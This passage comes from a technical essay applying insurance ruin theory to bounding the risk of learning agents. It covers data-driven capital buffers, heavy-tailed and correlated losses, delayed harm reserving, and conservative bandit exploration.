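buffer = the largest value, over all possible distributions P, of (log(1/δ) − n·D(data‖P))/r(P),

where a negative value counts as zero. In their notation this is n·f\*, and f\* is called the pointwise minimal safe profile. The formula considers every distribution that could have produced the data and calculates the capital each would require. It lowers the requirement for distributions that explain the data badly, because a sample that misleading is itself unlikely.

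For one-unit bets with an observed share of losses q below one half, the formula simplifies to

buffer = n(q\* − q), where H(q\*) = H(q) + log(1/δ)/n.

Here H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), and q\* is the solution that is at most one half. With 200 losses in 500 bets and δ = 0.1%, q\* is 44.4% and the buffer is 21.9 units, compared with 17.0 under the plug-in rule.

The 44.4% loss rate sets the requirement. Bets with that rate have roughly a 14% chance of producing a record like this one. To keep the combined probability of such a record and ruin at 0.1%, the insurer must limit the probability of ruin after such a record to about 0.7%. The adjustment coefficient at that loss rate is 0.226, so the capital rule gives log(1/0.007)/0.226, or about 22 units. If the true loss rate is 40%, the average ruin bound under this rule is about 0.08%, which meets the target in this case.

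Henkes and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity condition, any rule that always gives at least this buffer is safe. A rule that varies continuously with the data is unsafe if it gives less at some point where a possible distribution requires more. Both results are asymptotic. They concern the exponential rate at which the ruin probability falls as n and log(1/δ) grow in proportion, and ignore factors that change more slowly.

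### When no amount of capital is enough

The buffer is infinite when a distribution with almost no edge could still explain the data well enough, because the capital such a distribution requires has no upper limit. Henkes and colleagues define a critical exponent, the relative entropy between the data and the closest distributions whose adjustment coefficient approaches zero. A finite buffer exists if c is below this exponent but not if c is above it.

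For one-unit bets with 40% losses, the critical exponent is log 2 − H(0.4) = 0.0201 per observation. By the formula, 100 observations can't support a ruin target below exp(−2.01), or about 13%, however much capital the insurer has. A target of 0.1% needs about 343 observations. Once the insurer has that many, additional data lower the buffer quickly at first:

| Observations, 40% of them losses | Safe buffer for δ = 0.001 |
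|---|---|
| 343 or fewer | no amount is enough |
| 344 | 32.6 |
| 400 | 24.9 |
| 500 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 |
| 5,000 | 17.3 |
| Odds known exactly | 17.0 |

These figures are asymptotic, so they can be inaccurate for real samples. An even bet produces 40 or fewer losses in 100 with probability 2.8%, so the true limit for 100 observations is nearer 3% than 13%. The same calculation reduces the 343 observations to about 250 but does not remove the limit.

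The number of observations needed rises faster than the capital as the edge shrinks:

| Observed losses | Observations needed for δ = 0.001 | Capital if the odds were known |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53 | 7 |
| 40% | 344 | 18 |
| 45% | 1,380 | 35 |
| 49% | 34,537 | 173 |

Halving a small edge doubles the capital an agent needs to keep its probability of ruin the same, but quadruples the observations it needs to estimate the edge with the same relative precision. An agent with a weak edge is therefore likely to run short of data before capital.

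The one-period problem of Gerrard and Tsanakas has no such limit. With exponential losses, even a single observation gives a finite, though very large, capital requirement. Lifetime ruin is different because the insurer first has to establish that it makes money on average.

### Normal increments, insurance claims and a test

If gains and losses follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the insurer needs only the sample mean m and the sample variance v. For a positive m, the safe buffer is

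n(m − √(m² − v(exp(2c) − 1)))/2.

When the expression under the root is negative, no finite buffer is safe. With m = 1, v = 1 and δ = 0.001, the insurer needs at least 20 observations for a finite buffer to be safe. With 50 observations, the buffer is 4.4 units, compared with 3.5 from the estimated coefficient.

Henkes and colleagues also solve the case in which each increment is the difference between two exponential variables. This covers the Cramér–Lundberg insurer with exponential claims, because its premium income between claims is exponential too. If the insurer estimates a loading of 10% from its records, it needs 3,043 past claims before any finite buffer can be safe at δ = 0.001. With 5,000 claims, the safe buffer is 94 times the average claim, compared with 76 times if the loading were known to be 10%.

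Three rules were tested on samples of 50 outcomes from a normal distribution with an average gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. For each rule, the Lundberg bound was averaged over many samples and its exponent compared with the target. The exponent was below the target for the plug-in rule and close to it for the normal formula. A third rule, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution, was safer than required. This ordering agrees with the theory, but the test covers only one distribution and one sample size. The third rule was also slow to compute, so each of its three runs used only 500 samples, which may be too few to include the rare lucky samples that cause much of the risk.

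### Losses that never appeared in the data

Suppose an insurer doesn't know the shape of its loss distribution, only that E[exp(−aX)] ≤ 1 for some positive a, which guarantees that r is at least a. Henkes and colleagues prove that the insurer can't hold less capital by using its data to show that r is much larger. If the true r is above a, the formula eventually gives log(1/δ)/a whatever the data show.

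A very rare, very large loss can lower r without appearing in the sample. For example, r is 0.405 for the one-unit bet with 40% losses. Adding a loss of 100 units with a probability of one in 2.9 million lowers r to about 0.107. With a set to 0.1, the guarantee still holds, and 500 observations would almost certainly not include the loss. The insurer can't rule out such a loss, so the formula requires a reserve of 69 units instead of 17.

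This requirement is far more cautious than this loss justifies. With 17 units, the extra loss raises the actual ruin probability only from about 0.10% to 0.12%, because the surplus soon grows too large for a single loss of 100 to exhaust it. The adjustment coefficient describes ruin well only when the capital is large compared with the losses. But larger and rarer losses could be missing from the data, which put no upper limit on their size.

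The remedy is a second limit, E[exp(−bX)] ≤ B, for some b larger than a. This keeps the chance of a loss greater than x below B·exp(−bx), so unseen losses can't be made arbitrarily large with only a negligible change in relative entropy. The buffer then depends on the data again, and a computer can find it by searching over one number and solving a small optimization problem at each step. The third rule in the test used this limit, with B set to twice the true value of E[exp(−bX)]. A real insurer would have to get B from outside its own record, such as from a cap on payouts.

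Bandit researchers had found the same obstacle. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, consider an agent that samples several arms until it can name the one with the highest average reward, with an error probability of at most δ. If the rewards have no upper limit, the agent needs an infinite number of samples on average, even when very large rewards are exponentially rare. This is because for any arm, there is another possible arm that produces almost identical data but whose rare, huge reward gives it a much higher average. If a limit on the size or moments of the rewards is known, the agent can finish with a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ). The proof that the third rule is safe uses an inequality from a later paper on this problem, *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn, 2019).

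### Safety judged before the data arrive

The 0.1% in these examples is the chance of ruin calculated before the insurer sees any data, when both the sample and the future are random. Once an insurer has seen its sample, its chance of ruin can be higher than 0.1%. Gerrard and Tsanakas describe this as a regulator's view. If many independent insurers follow the same rule, the regulator should expect 0.1% of them to fail. An individual insurer may be less satisfied with this figure, since its own sample is already fixed.

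The criterion gives strange results when the record is bad. After 500 bets, the formula gives an infinite buffer if 55% were losses, but a buffer of zero if 60% were. The buffer falls to zero because the model assumes that the bet has an edge, and the chance of such a bet producing 60% losses is already below the tolerated 0.1%. Henkes and colleagues stress that a zero buffer does not mean there is no risk of ruin after such a record.

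An agent that sees 60% losses should stop betting. The rule can include this by refusing the bet whenever the sample shows an average loss or the buffer is infinite. Refusals can't cause ruin, so the original guarantee still holds. The modified rule also covers bets with no edge, which the theorem excludes. By a standard bound on binomial probabilities, such a bet has at most a δ chance of producing a record good enough for the rule to accept it.

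### Bayesian and robust alternatives

A Bayesian insurer starts with a prior, a distribution that describes its beliefs about the odds, updates it with the data, and averages the ruin probability over the updated beliefs. Ganesh, Green and colleagues (1998), in *Bayesian network management*, apply this to a roulette player who has watched a wheel and believes that it favours black. They find that treating the observed share of black as the true probability gives a very misleading estimate of the ruin probability when the player has a large starting capital. Most of the remaining risk comes from the chance, which may be small, that the wheel is much less favourable than it looked.

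Their limiting formula gives the same buffer as Henkes and colleagues' formula for one-unit bets when the record is favourable. In *A large deviation principle for Dirichlet posteriors* (2000), Ganesh and O'Connell extend it to other gambles, and the exponent has the same form as the one behind f\*. Their proof requires bounded losses and a Dirichlet process prior. This agreement isn't guaranteed in general, because *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) warns that reversing Sanov's theorem to describe updated beliefs can fail for some families of distributions.

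The two methods give different answers when the record is unfavourable. After 60% losses, the Bayesian player expects ruin, while the other formula gives a buffer of zero. The Bayesian answer is also a probability given the observed data. A player who starts with all win rates equally likely and then sees 60 wins in 100 still assigns a 2.3% probability to the bet having no edge, and no amount of capital can reduce the ruin probability below that.

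Robust methods set the capital for the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the data. Van Parys, Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) prove in *From Data to Decisions* that, when relative entropy measures the distance, this is the least cautious safe method for predicting an expected cost. It is not the least cautious for ruin, because it treats every distribution within that distance as equally plausible. If 40% of 500 recorded bets lost, the worst distribution within a relative entropy of 0.0138 loses 48.3% of the time and requires about 100 units of capital. The formula of Henkes and colleagues requires 22 because it accounts for how poorly that distribution fits the record.

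*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) measures the distance between two models by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. This avoids a problem with relative entropy, which can be infinite between two models that produce nearly the same samples. Under mild conditions, the worst-case ruin probability equals the original model's probability of coming within a certain distance of ruin, so the insurer can in effect keep its simple model and move the ruin boundary closer.

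### When the agent collects its own data

The theorem of Henkes and colleagues assumes that the n past outcomes are independent and that future outcomes follow the same distribution. A learning agent can violate both assumptions, even if the odds of each action never change.

An agent that picks the action with the best record tends to pick one that was lucky. If it tries ten even bets 100 times each, the chance that at least one shows 40 or fewer losses is 25%, compared with 2.8% for a single bet chosen in advance. The agent can correct for this by using δ/10 for each action, since the total chance of a mistake is at most the sum of the separate chances. For an action with 40% losses and δ = 0.001, this raises the observations needed from about 343 to 457.

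The agent may also decide when to stop testing. If it keeps testing an even bet until the record would justify a finite buffer, it will eventually get such a record, though this could take an extremely long time. Fixing the sample size in advance removes that certainty. So does a standard of evidence that rises as testing continues, such as a time-uniform bound based on Ville's inequality.

The theorem assumes that collecting the past sample put no capital at risk, but Riou and colleagues' agent risks its capital from the first observation. Testing a bet can therefore require more capital than the bet itself. If an agent with 18 units tests a bet 344 times and the bet turns out to be even, the agent has a one-in-three chance of ruin before the test ends. It needs 69 units to keep that risk below 0.1%, according to the earlier bound for fair bets over a limited horizon.

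If the test succeeds, however, the agent hardly needs the theorem. For example, an agent that loses 40% of 500 one-unit bets gains 100 units, while the safe buffer is only 22. In all three cases with explicit formulas, a finite positive buffer is at most half of what the agent earned while collecting the sample. An agent that gathers data at full stakes and keeps its winnings will therefore already hold enough capital by the time the formula gives a finite answer.

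The formula is more useful when the record comes from a simulator, another agent or trials at a lower stake. At a tenth of the stake, the 344 trials require a reserve of about 7 units instead of 69. If the agent loses 40% of 500 such bets, it gains 10 units and needs a reserve of 22 to continue at the full stake. This works only if the odds at the full stake are the same as in the trials.

The odds can also change after the agent has estimated them. If the loss rate rises from 40% to 45% after the agent has set aside its 22 units, the ruin probability becomes 1.2%, twelve times the target. Gerrard and Tsanakas also exclude such changes from their analysis, and note that discarding outdated observations leaves a smaller sample and so raises the capital requirement. An agent in a changing environment may never collect 344 observations that are still relevant.

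*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) relaxes the independence assumption by using data from a single run of a Markov chain, in which each outcome can depend on the one before. But the decision maker still acts only after collecting the data. An exploring agent's decisions determine which data it sees next, and the safe-buffer theorem doesn't cover this feedback.

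## Large, linked and late losses

The exponential bounds of ruin theory assume that very large claims are rare enough, that no hidden cause affects every claim, and that the insurer learns of each loss in time to react. Real losses often break these assumptions. Insurers have remedies for each problem, and an exploring agent can use some of them.

### Ruin by a single claim

An insurer with an average claim of 1 and a loading of 20% needs little capital if its claims follow an exponential distribution. The exact formula, exp(−B/6)/1.2, gives 40 units for a ruin probability of 0.1% and 82 for one in a million. Suppose instead that claims follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses, in which the chance of a claim above x is

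(1 + x/1.5)^(−2.5).

The average claim is still 1. The exponent 2.5 is called the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a tail this heavy there is no adjustment coefficient, so Lundberg's inequality gives no bound.

Veraverbeke (1977) and Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982) found the formula that applies instead. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives it in a form equivalent to

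P(ruin) ≈ (1/(θm)) × ∫ P(Y > z) dz, with z running from B to infinity,

for large B. Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, proves it from the idea of "one big jump". If nothing unusual happens, the surplus after n claims is close to B + nθm. The next claim causes ruin if it is larger than that. Adding up these chances over all n gives approximately the integral above. The theorem requires a subexponential tail, which roughly means that when the sum of several claims is very large, one of them usually accounts for most of it.

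For the Pareto claims, the formula gives 5 × (1 + B/1.5)^(−1.5).

| Tolerated ruin probability | Capital, exponential claims | Capital, Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 440 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68 | 9,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82 | 44,000 |

Cutting the ruin probability tenfold takes 14 more units of capital when claims are exponential, and about 4.6 times as much capital when they are Pareto. The Pareto figures are approximations, and a correction raises the first from 440 to about 465. Zachary notes that useful upper bounds for a given amount of capital are still hard to find, so a designer who faces heavy tails has only an estimate of the ruin probability, not the guaranteed upper bound that Lundberg's inequality gives for light tails.

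Heavy-tailed ruin also comes without warning. An insurer with exponential claims and 40 units of capital is most likely to fail through a long bad run. About 200 claims arrive in the time it expects 167, and they average 1.2 units instead of 1. The insurer could notice this and react. Under heavy tails, one large loss causes ruin while the rest of the process behaves normally, according to *Efficient Simulation and Conditional Functional Limit Theorems for Ruinous Heavy-tailed Random Walks* (2010). About one Pareto claim in 1.5 million exceeds 440 units, so the insurer's records would almost certainly not contain one. An agent that watched only its surplus would get no warning either.

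The capital requirement is also very sensitive to the tail. If the tail index is 2 instead of 2.5 and the average claim is the same, the insurer needs about 5,000 units of capital instead of 440 for a ruin probability of 0.1%. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses this difficulty for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. It calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, a government survey asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta.

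Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Under their assumptions, counting the imagined ones gives better estimates than using past losses alone. The result depends on underwriters assigning sensible numbers to events they have never seen. The jump from 440 to 5,000 units shows how much a modest error about the tail can matter.

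### Limits and reinsurance

Insurers protect themselves against large claims by capping what a policy pays or by buying reinsurance for the part of each claim above a fixed amount. Suppose a reinsurer pays everything above 20 units per claim, which is only 1.8% of the average cost of the Pareto claims. If the insurer keeps a 20% loading on the rest, its adjustment coefficient is 0.080, and it needs about 86 units of capital for a ruin probability of one in a thousand and 172 for one in a million. Even if the reinsurer charges three times the expected cost of its share, the capital needed for one in a thousand rises only to 99 units.

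A reinsurance contract can also cover the largest claims, whatever their size. In *Finite-time ruin probabilities under large-claim reinsurance treaties for heavy-tailed claim sizes*, Albrecher, Chen and colleagues let the capital and the length of the contract grow in proportion. They show that if the reinsurer pays the k largest claims, ruin typically takes k + 1 large ones. With a tail index of 2.5, once capital and contract length are large, doubling both divides the ruin probability by about 2.8 without reinsurance, by about 8 if the contract covers the largest claim, and by about 23 if it covers the two largest.

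They also study a contract in which the reinsurer pays only the amount by which the largest claim exceeds the second largest. The insurer in effect pays the second-largest claim twice, so two claims can ruin it at half the size needed when the reinsurer pays the whole of the largest claim. At the same tail index and with the same premium left after paying for reinsurance, ruin is 32 times as likely as it is with that fuller cover.

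An agent's operator can set a similar limit through permissions, for example by capping payments or restricting the agent to one database. As with Chen's split refund, the limit has to apply to the whole loss, not just to each step. Backups are closer to reinsurance, because they leave the operator with only the cost of restoring the data. An operator may also be able to buy insurance, but a payout doesn't restore lost data or heal an injured patient, so a limit on that kind of harm helps only if it prevents the damage.

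### A cause that every claim shares

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a one-unit bet wins 60% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that the bet is even. Its overall chance of winning the first bet is 59.5%. If that figure applied independently to every bet, 18 units of capital would keep the ruin probability at 0.1%. The actual probability is

0.05 + 0.95 × (2/3)^B,

because an agent that never stops is certain to be ruined by an even bet. This is 6.6% with 10 units of capital, 5.1% with 18 and 5.0% with a thousand. No amount of capital takes it below 5%, just as none could take the Bayesian player's risk below 2.3%.

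Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011) work out the general case in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*. An unknown parameter, such as the average claim size, is drawn at random once and applies to every claim. For any given value, the claims are independent and the usual ruin formulas hold. The overall ruin probability is the average of those formulas over all possible values. As capital grows, the overall ruin probability falls towards a limit, which is the probability that the drawn value violates the net profit condition.

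In one of their examples, claims follow an exponential distribution given a shared parameter, which itself follows a gamma distribution. Individually, the claims then have a Pareto distribution, and with suitable numbers it is the same one as before, with an average of 1 and a tail index of 2.5. At a loading of 20%, an insurer with 440 units has a ruin probability of about 0.1% if the claims are independent. If they share the hidden parameter, the probability is about 22.5%, and no amount of capital brings it below 22.4%. A designer who studied only the sizes of the claims could not tell these two cases apart.

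Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel (2013), in *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence*, find the same pattern in a wide class of models. The ruin probability is close to a constant plus a term inversely proportional to capital. In the gamma example, it is roughly 0.224 + 0.45/B, where B is the capital, so raising capital from 100 units to 1,000 lowers it from 22.8% to 22.4%.

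The constant disappears if premiums exceed expected claims even under the worst possible parameter. The ruin probability is then at most what it would be under that parameter, so it falls exponentially as capital grows. The same reasoning lets an agent with several permitted actions bound its ruin probability using the smallest of the actions' adjustment coefficients.

A shared cause can also be temporary. Afonso, Egídio dos Reis and Waters (2009), in *Numerical evaluation of continuous time ruin probabilities for a portfolio*, simulate an insurer with five groups of customers, each with about 1,000 claims a year. With 250 units of capital, the insurer has a 0.9% chance of ruin within 10 years. If the expected number of claims in each group varies from year to year between 800 and 1,200 but keeps the same average, the chance rises to 17.1%. In a bad year, the claims within a group no longer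 average out, because they all share that year's higher rate.

Insurers usually diversify to reduce risk, but this only works when losses have different causes. The fleet operator in the earlier delivery example needed a reserve of 9,500 points if robots were lost independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software has a fault that doubles the risk of destruction to 2% per trip. If every robot runs that software, the fault would make the direct route lose points on average, so the probability of ruin is at least 5% however large the fleet and the reserve.

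If the operator instead runs ten different programs, each on a tenth of the fleet, the route stays profitable as long as no more than two have the fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that three or more programs have it is 1.2%. But programs trained on the same data may well share their faults, and ten copies of one program carry the same risk as a single program.

Another remedy is for the agent to stop. In the earlier example of a bet that may be even, suppose the agent updates its beliefs after every result. With 50 units of capital and a tolerated ruin probability of 0.1%, the exponential gate lets it continue as long as it estimates at least a 53.4% chance of winning the next bet, so it stops once it considers the bet about 66% likely to be even.

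The agent's overall ruin probability is then at most 0.1% instead of 5%. If the bet really wins 60% of the time, the agent has at most a 2.8% chance of ever giving it up. This guarantee follows from the adaptive bound, but it depends on the agent's initial beliefs and doesn't cover a shared cause that the agent never considered.

### Losses that cause more losses

One claim can also raise the chance of the next. Computer attacks and natural disasters, for instance, often produce claims in clusters. Actuaries model this with a Hawkes process, in which the claim rate λ jumps by η after each claim and then drifts back towards a normal level b at speed a:

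dλ = a(b − λ)dt + η dN,

where dN is 1 when a claim arrives and 0 otherwise. On average, each claim directly triggers η/a more, which can trigger others in turn. Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath (2026), in *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims*, give the net profit condition for this model. The premium rate c must satisfy

c > b·E[Y]/(1 − η/a).

When claims can trigger further claims, the ruin probability still falls exponentially with capital as long as premium income exceeds average claims, including the triggered ones. Ruin is certain if premiums don't exceed that average, or if each claim triggers at least one more on average.

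Claims that trigger other claims can greatly reduce the loading. With a normal rate of one claim per unit of time, an average claim of 1 and a premium of 1.2, the loading looks like 20%. If every ten claims directly trigger one more, the average claim rate is 1.11 and the true loading is only 8%. If every six claims trigger one more, the loading is zero and no amount of capital is enough to prevent ruin.

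For exponential claims, a valid adjustment coefficient r can be found by treating each original claim and everything it triggers as one large claim that arrives at once. This can only overstate the risk, since the insurer really pays some of it later. If each claim directly triggers k more on average, r is the positive solution of

(1 + 1.2r)(1 − r) = exp(1.2kr).

By Lundberg's bound, the insurer needs 41 units to keep its ruin probability at 0.1% if claims don't cluster. It needs 59 with k = 0.05 and 104 with k = 0.1. Most of the increase comes from the lost loading, since an insurer with independent claims at the same average rate as k = 0.1 would need 93.

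An agent's errors can cluster in the same way. A coding agent that misunderstands how a program works may build several later changes on the mistake. If the agent counts only the first error when it calculates its loading, the result will be too high. In the model of Aubert and colleagues, shareholders can add capital when the surplus runs low. An agent's operator could do the same, but without a positive loading this only delays ruin.

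An agent can also pause after a loss, while an insurer usually has to honour the policies it has already sold. Pausing helps if the danger fades with time, as the extra claim rate does in the Hawkes model. If the danger comes from a faulty file still in use, the agent has to find and undo the error before it continues.

### Harm that shows up later

An insurer may learn of a loss years after the accident that caused it. Actuaries call such losses incurred but not reported, and the insurer has to hold a reserve for them before anyone has made a claim. The standard chain-ladder method estimates this reserve by using the reporting pattern of earlier years to project the losses still unreported from later years.

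The following example shows the total claims reported so far for accidents in each of four years. For simplicity, all claims arrive within three years after the year of the accident.

| Accidents in | By the end of that year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 160 | 180 | 189 |
| Year 2 | 120 | 200 | 234 | |
| Year 3 | 110 | 168 | | |
| Year 4 | 130 | | | |

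The method fills in the empty cells in four steps:

1. In the first three rows, total claims grew from 330 to 528 between the first and second columns, a factor of 1.6.
2. In the first two rows, they grew from 360 to 414 between the second and third columns, a factor of 1.15.
3. In the first row, they grew from 180 to 189 between the last two columns, a factor of 1.05.
4. Multiply the latest figure in each row by the factors it has yet to go through. For Year 4, this gives 130 × 1.6 × 1.15 × 1.05 = 251.

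The expected totals for Years 2, 3 and 4 are 246, 203 and 251. The unreported parts are 12, 35 and 121, so the insurer needs a reserve of 168. If its accounts show a surplus of 150 without this reserve, it can expect to be 18 units short once all the claims arrive.

The same gap can mislead an agent. If each row is a batch of software changes and each column is the time users take to find the faults, the gains are visible at once but some of the losses are not, so the visible surplus is higher than the true one. The error is larger when the agent is expanding. With the reporting pattern in the table, an agent that doubles its activity every year sees losses equal to only 71% of those it is causing. If its true losses are 20% larger than its gains, they look 15% smaller. The agent would continue to expand a losing activity because the gains appear to exceed the losses.

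Delay also weakens the EXPLOIT rule, which closes an action's account when its capital runs out. If an action loses one unit every time and each loss takes 20 rounds to appear, an account of 5 units closes after 25 losses instead of 5. Delay also distorts the data-driven buffer, because missing losses make the edge look larger than it is.

Chain-ladder estimates are least reliable for recent activity, which is a serious problem for an agent that keeps trying new actions. In the example, 72% of the reserve depends on the single figure for Year 4. If no claims had arrived for that year, the method would set its reserve at zero. It would likewise estimate zero harm from a new action whose harm hasn't appeared yet.

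The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method avoids this by starting from an independent estimate of the total loss. If the insurer expects Year 4 to cost 240 and, based on the reporting pattern, 48% of claims are still to come, the reserve is 116 regardless of what has been reported so far. An agent could base its initial estimate on similar actions. For an entirely new kind of action, it would need to get both the estimate and the reporting pattern from outside its own experience.

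The agent can also limit how many actions are awaiting results. Suppose it has 50 units of capital and each action can lose at most 10. If it reserves 10 units for every action whose harm could still appear, it can have at most five such actions pending at once, and their combined losses can't exceed its capital. This slows exploration when harm takes a long time to appear, and it works only if the agent knows the largest possible loss and the longest possible delay.

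### Does delay raise the risk of ruin?

*Bonus-malus Systems vs Delays in Claim Settlements* (Osatakul, Li and Wu, 2024) studies an insurer that changes its premium according to recent claims. Each period brings at most one main claim, which can lead to one related claim. The insurer pays the related claim either at once or one period later. The premium has five levels, and it moves down one level after a period with low claims and up one after a period with high claims.

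They compared an insurer that sets the premium from reported claims with one that uses only settled claims. The table gives each insurer's probability of ruin within 20 periods if it starts with 20 units of capital.

| Link between main and related claims | Chance that payment is delayed | Premium based on reported claims | Premium based on settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
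| Weak | 80% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Strong | 20% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Strong | 80% | 11.1% | 11.3% |

A higher chance of delay lowered the ruin probability, because the insurer collected more premiums before it had to pay. Waiting for claims to settle before changing the premium usually raised the ruin probability, especially when delays were common and claims were weakly linked. But when claims were strongly linked, delays were common and capital was 30 units or more, the insurer that waited did slightly better.

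An insurer is ruined when it can't pay, so paying later gives it more time. This benefit doesn't apply to harm that an agent has already done. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, the damage is final even if nobody notices for a month. The comparison between reported and settled claims is more relevant, and it suggests that an agent should respond to the first credible sign of harm, before anyone has confirmed the full extent of the damage.

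The study by Osatakul and colleagues gives only limited support for this, because they assume that the insurer learns the exact size of every claim immediately and pays at most one period late. Reports of harm from an agent's actions can be wrong, so a system that reacted to every report would sometimes give up safe actions.

### Premiums that follow experience

Insurers use credibility theory to decide how far a customer's own record should change the premium. The estimated loss is a weighted average,

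Z × (the customer's own average) + (1 − Z) × (the group's average), where Z = n/(n + K).

Here n is the number of years on record, and K is the variance in one customer's losses from year to year divided by the variance in true average losses across customers. If K is 30 and a customer has averaged losses of 3 a year over 10 years, while similar customers average 7, then Z is 25% and the estimate is 6. An agent could use the same formula for an action it has tried only a few times, relying mostly on results from similar actions at first and on the action's own record later.

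Adapting premiums to past claims can raise or lower the risk of ruin. *On the ruin problem for some adapted premium rules* (Asmussen, 1999) compares a fixed premium with one set from the average of past claims plus a loading. When claims are light-tailed, the adapted premium typically gives a larger adjustment coefficient and so a lower ruin probability. When claims are heavy-tailed, the ruin probability is typically at least as high as with a fixed premium.

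Much of this difference comes from how ruin happens. With light tails, the most likely route to ruin is a long run of bad claims, which raises the premium while the insurer can still benefit. With heavy tails, the claim that causes ruin usually follows an ordinary record, so the premium has not risen beforehand. *Ultimate ruin probability in discrete time with Bühlmann credibility premium adjustments* likewise finds that the amount of past data used to set the premium affects insurers with light-tailed claims quite differently from those with heavy-tailed claims.

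Afonso and colleagues compare two versions of the five-group insurer, one that knows the true average of its total claims and one that starts from five years of data and updates its premiums every year. When the claim rates are stable, updating raises the 10-year ruin probability from 0.9% to 1.3% with 250 units of capital, and from 1.3% to 2.2% with 450 units and a smaller loading. In simulations where the insurer ended a year in ruin, the updated premium had been about 1% too low the year before.

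This measures the disadvantage of having to estimate the average. It doesn't show that an uncertain insurer would do better by keeping its first estimate. The results for the separate groups show why updating can be worthwhile. When each group pays the same fixed premium and has a fifth of the capital, the most expensive group is almost certain to use up its share. Updating the premiums lowers that probability to 48%, but raises it from 5% to 32% for the cheapest groups, which are no longer protected by overpaying.

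Updating the premium is most useful when claims share an unknown cause. In the gamma example, no amount of capital could reduce the ruin probability below 22.4% under a fixed premium. If the insurer keeps resetting its premium to 1.2 times the average claim so far, it will eventually charge enough whatever the hidden parameter is. More capital can then make ruin as unlikely as the insurer wants. *On the risk of credibility premium rules* (Asmussen, Constantinescu and Thogersen, 2021) compares updated premiums with a fixed one under this kind of uncertainty, averaging the ruin probability over the insurer's initial beliefs. It gives full proofs for cases in which the unknown factor changes only the scale of the claims.

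An agent can't raise its income in this way, so it can only give up an action whose gain no longer covers its estimated loss. Even that can fail when losses are heavy-tailed, because the estimate keeps falling until the rare large loss occurs. The agent therefore needs a separate limit on the size of the loss, which must not be relaxed because an action has a good record.

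## Spending the surplus on exploration and reward

An insurer with a positive loading can survive indefinitely because it keeps part of what it earns. An agent can also spend its gains on trying new actions or on reward that permanently leaves the surplus.

### Exploration paid for by past gains

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Its present design is a default arm with a known average reward μ₀, and the new designs are K other arms. If μ(s) is the average reward of the arm played in round s, the company requires that after every round t

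μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t,

where α is the share of revenue it will give up, here 10%. The left side minus the right side is the margin it has banked. Each round on the default arm adds αμ₀ to the margin, and each round on an arm with average reward μᵢ changes it by μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀.

The company doesn't know the averages of the new arms, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with cautious estimates:

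1. UCB proposes the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. The algorithm calculates what the margin would be after playing that arm, using the lower confidence bound for every new arm.
3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

Suppose the default arm earns 0.5 on average and an untried arm might earn nothing. Each default round adds 0.05 to the margin and the first trial could reduce it by 0.45, so the company needs nine default rounds before it can try the new arm. As the lower bounds on the arms' earnings rise, trials use less of the margin, and an arm certain to earn more than 0.45 adds to it.

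A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays only the default arm until the margin would cover the worst regret of the whole experiment. This multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a term. Over n rounds its regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows very slowly with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second is the cost of safety. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The constants are large, though. In their simulation with five arms and 10,000 rounds, the proof allows more than 50,000 default rounds, so it says nothing useful about a run of that length. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measured the cost for agents that learn from comparisons between pairs of options. Over 10,000 rounds, one safe learner had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained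 counterpart, while always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of the safe learner.

### The margin as a surplus

The banked margin behaves like an insurer's surplus that starts at zero. Default rounds correspond to premiums, trials of poor arms to claims, and a breach of the constraint to ruin. But the constraint concerns average rewards, so an agent can satisfy it and still run out of money through bad luck. For example, an agent that repeatedly makes a one-unit bet with a 60% chance of gain never breaches the constraint, but if it starts with 10 units of capital, it has a 1.7% chance of eventually losing it all.

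*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received, but assumes that the default arm gives a known, constant reward. If that reward is random, even the best policy can violate the constraint.

Starting capital can cover the bad luck. For outcomes between −1 and 1 with an average gain of at least μ, the earlier shortcut for bounded steps gave r = 2μ. The same argument works if only the running total of average gains stays above μ per round, which is what the conservative constraint ensures. If the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ′, then

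P(ruin) ≤ δ′ + exp(−2(1 − α)μ₀B).

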